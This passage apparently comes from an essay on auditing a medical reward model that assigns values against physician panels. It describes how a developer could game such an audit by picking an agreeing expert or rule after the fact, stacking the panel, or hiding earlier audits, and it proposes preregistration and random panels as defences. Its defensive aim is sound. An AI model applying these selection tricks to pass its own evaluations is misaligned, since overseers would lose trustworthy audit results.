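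A developer whose model prefers R to 3.5 sure years could wait for the audit results, see that the model agrees with A, and then present A as the relevant expert. If each physician had a 20% chance of agreeing with the model, the developer would find at least one who agreed in 89% of ten-physician panels.

An inaccurate reward model can seem to match one expert even if the experts don't really differ. Suppose ten physicians all value R at 2.5 years, but their answers vary with a standard deviation of 1 year. The highest of the ten answers will be about 4 years on average. A model that values R at 4 years would then seem to match one physician almost exactly, although its value is 1.5 years higher than the one they all hold. Asking that physician again would probably reveal the error.

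Choosing the rule afterwards has the same effect. The developer could cite a QALY mandate to select A, the median to select B, or the duty of caution to select C. Each choice can be reasonably defended, so the selection is hard to detect from the final report alone.

To prevent this, the auditor can publish the panel, the questions, the selection rule and the fallback before anyone sees the model's results. The developer then can't switch standards unnoticed, but the selection rule may still be a poor one. A developer that knows surgeons tend to be bolder than other physicians could also appoint a panel of surgeons in advance. Or it could run several private audits and publish the plan for only the one it expects to pass, or train the model on the chosen expert's answers.

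An independent body could reduce these risks by choosing the panel at random, keeping some questions secret and requiring the developer to disclose earlier audits. A random panel can still be unrepresentative by chance, especially if it is small. If 30% of physicians share A's attitude and the rest are more cautious, the median of a panel of three will have A's attitude 22% of the time. With 15 physicians, that falls to 5%.

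Auditors sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, such as discovering that an expert misunderstood a question. They can then report the results under both the original and revised plans and explain the change. If they also publish the result under each expert's utility function, readers can see whether a different choice of standard would have changed the verdict.
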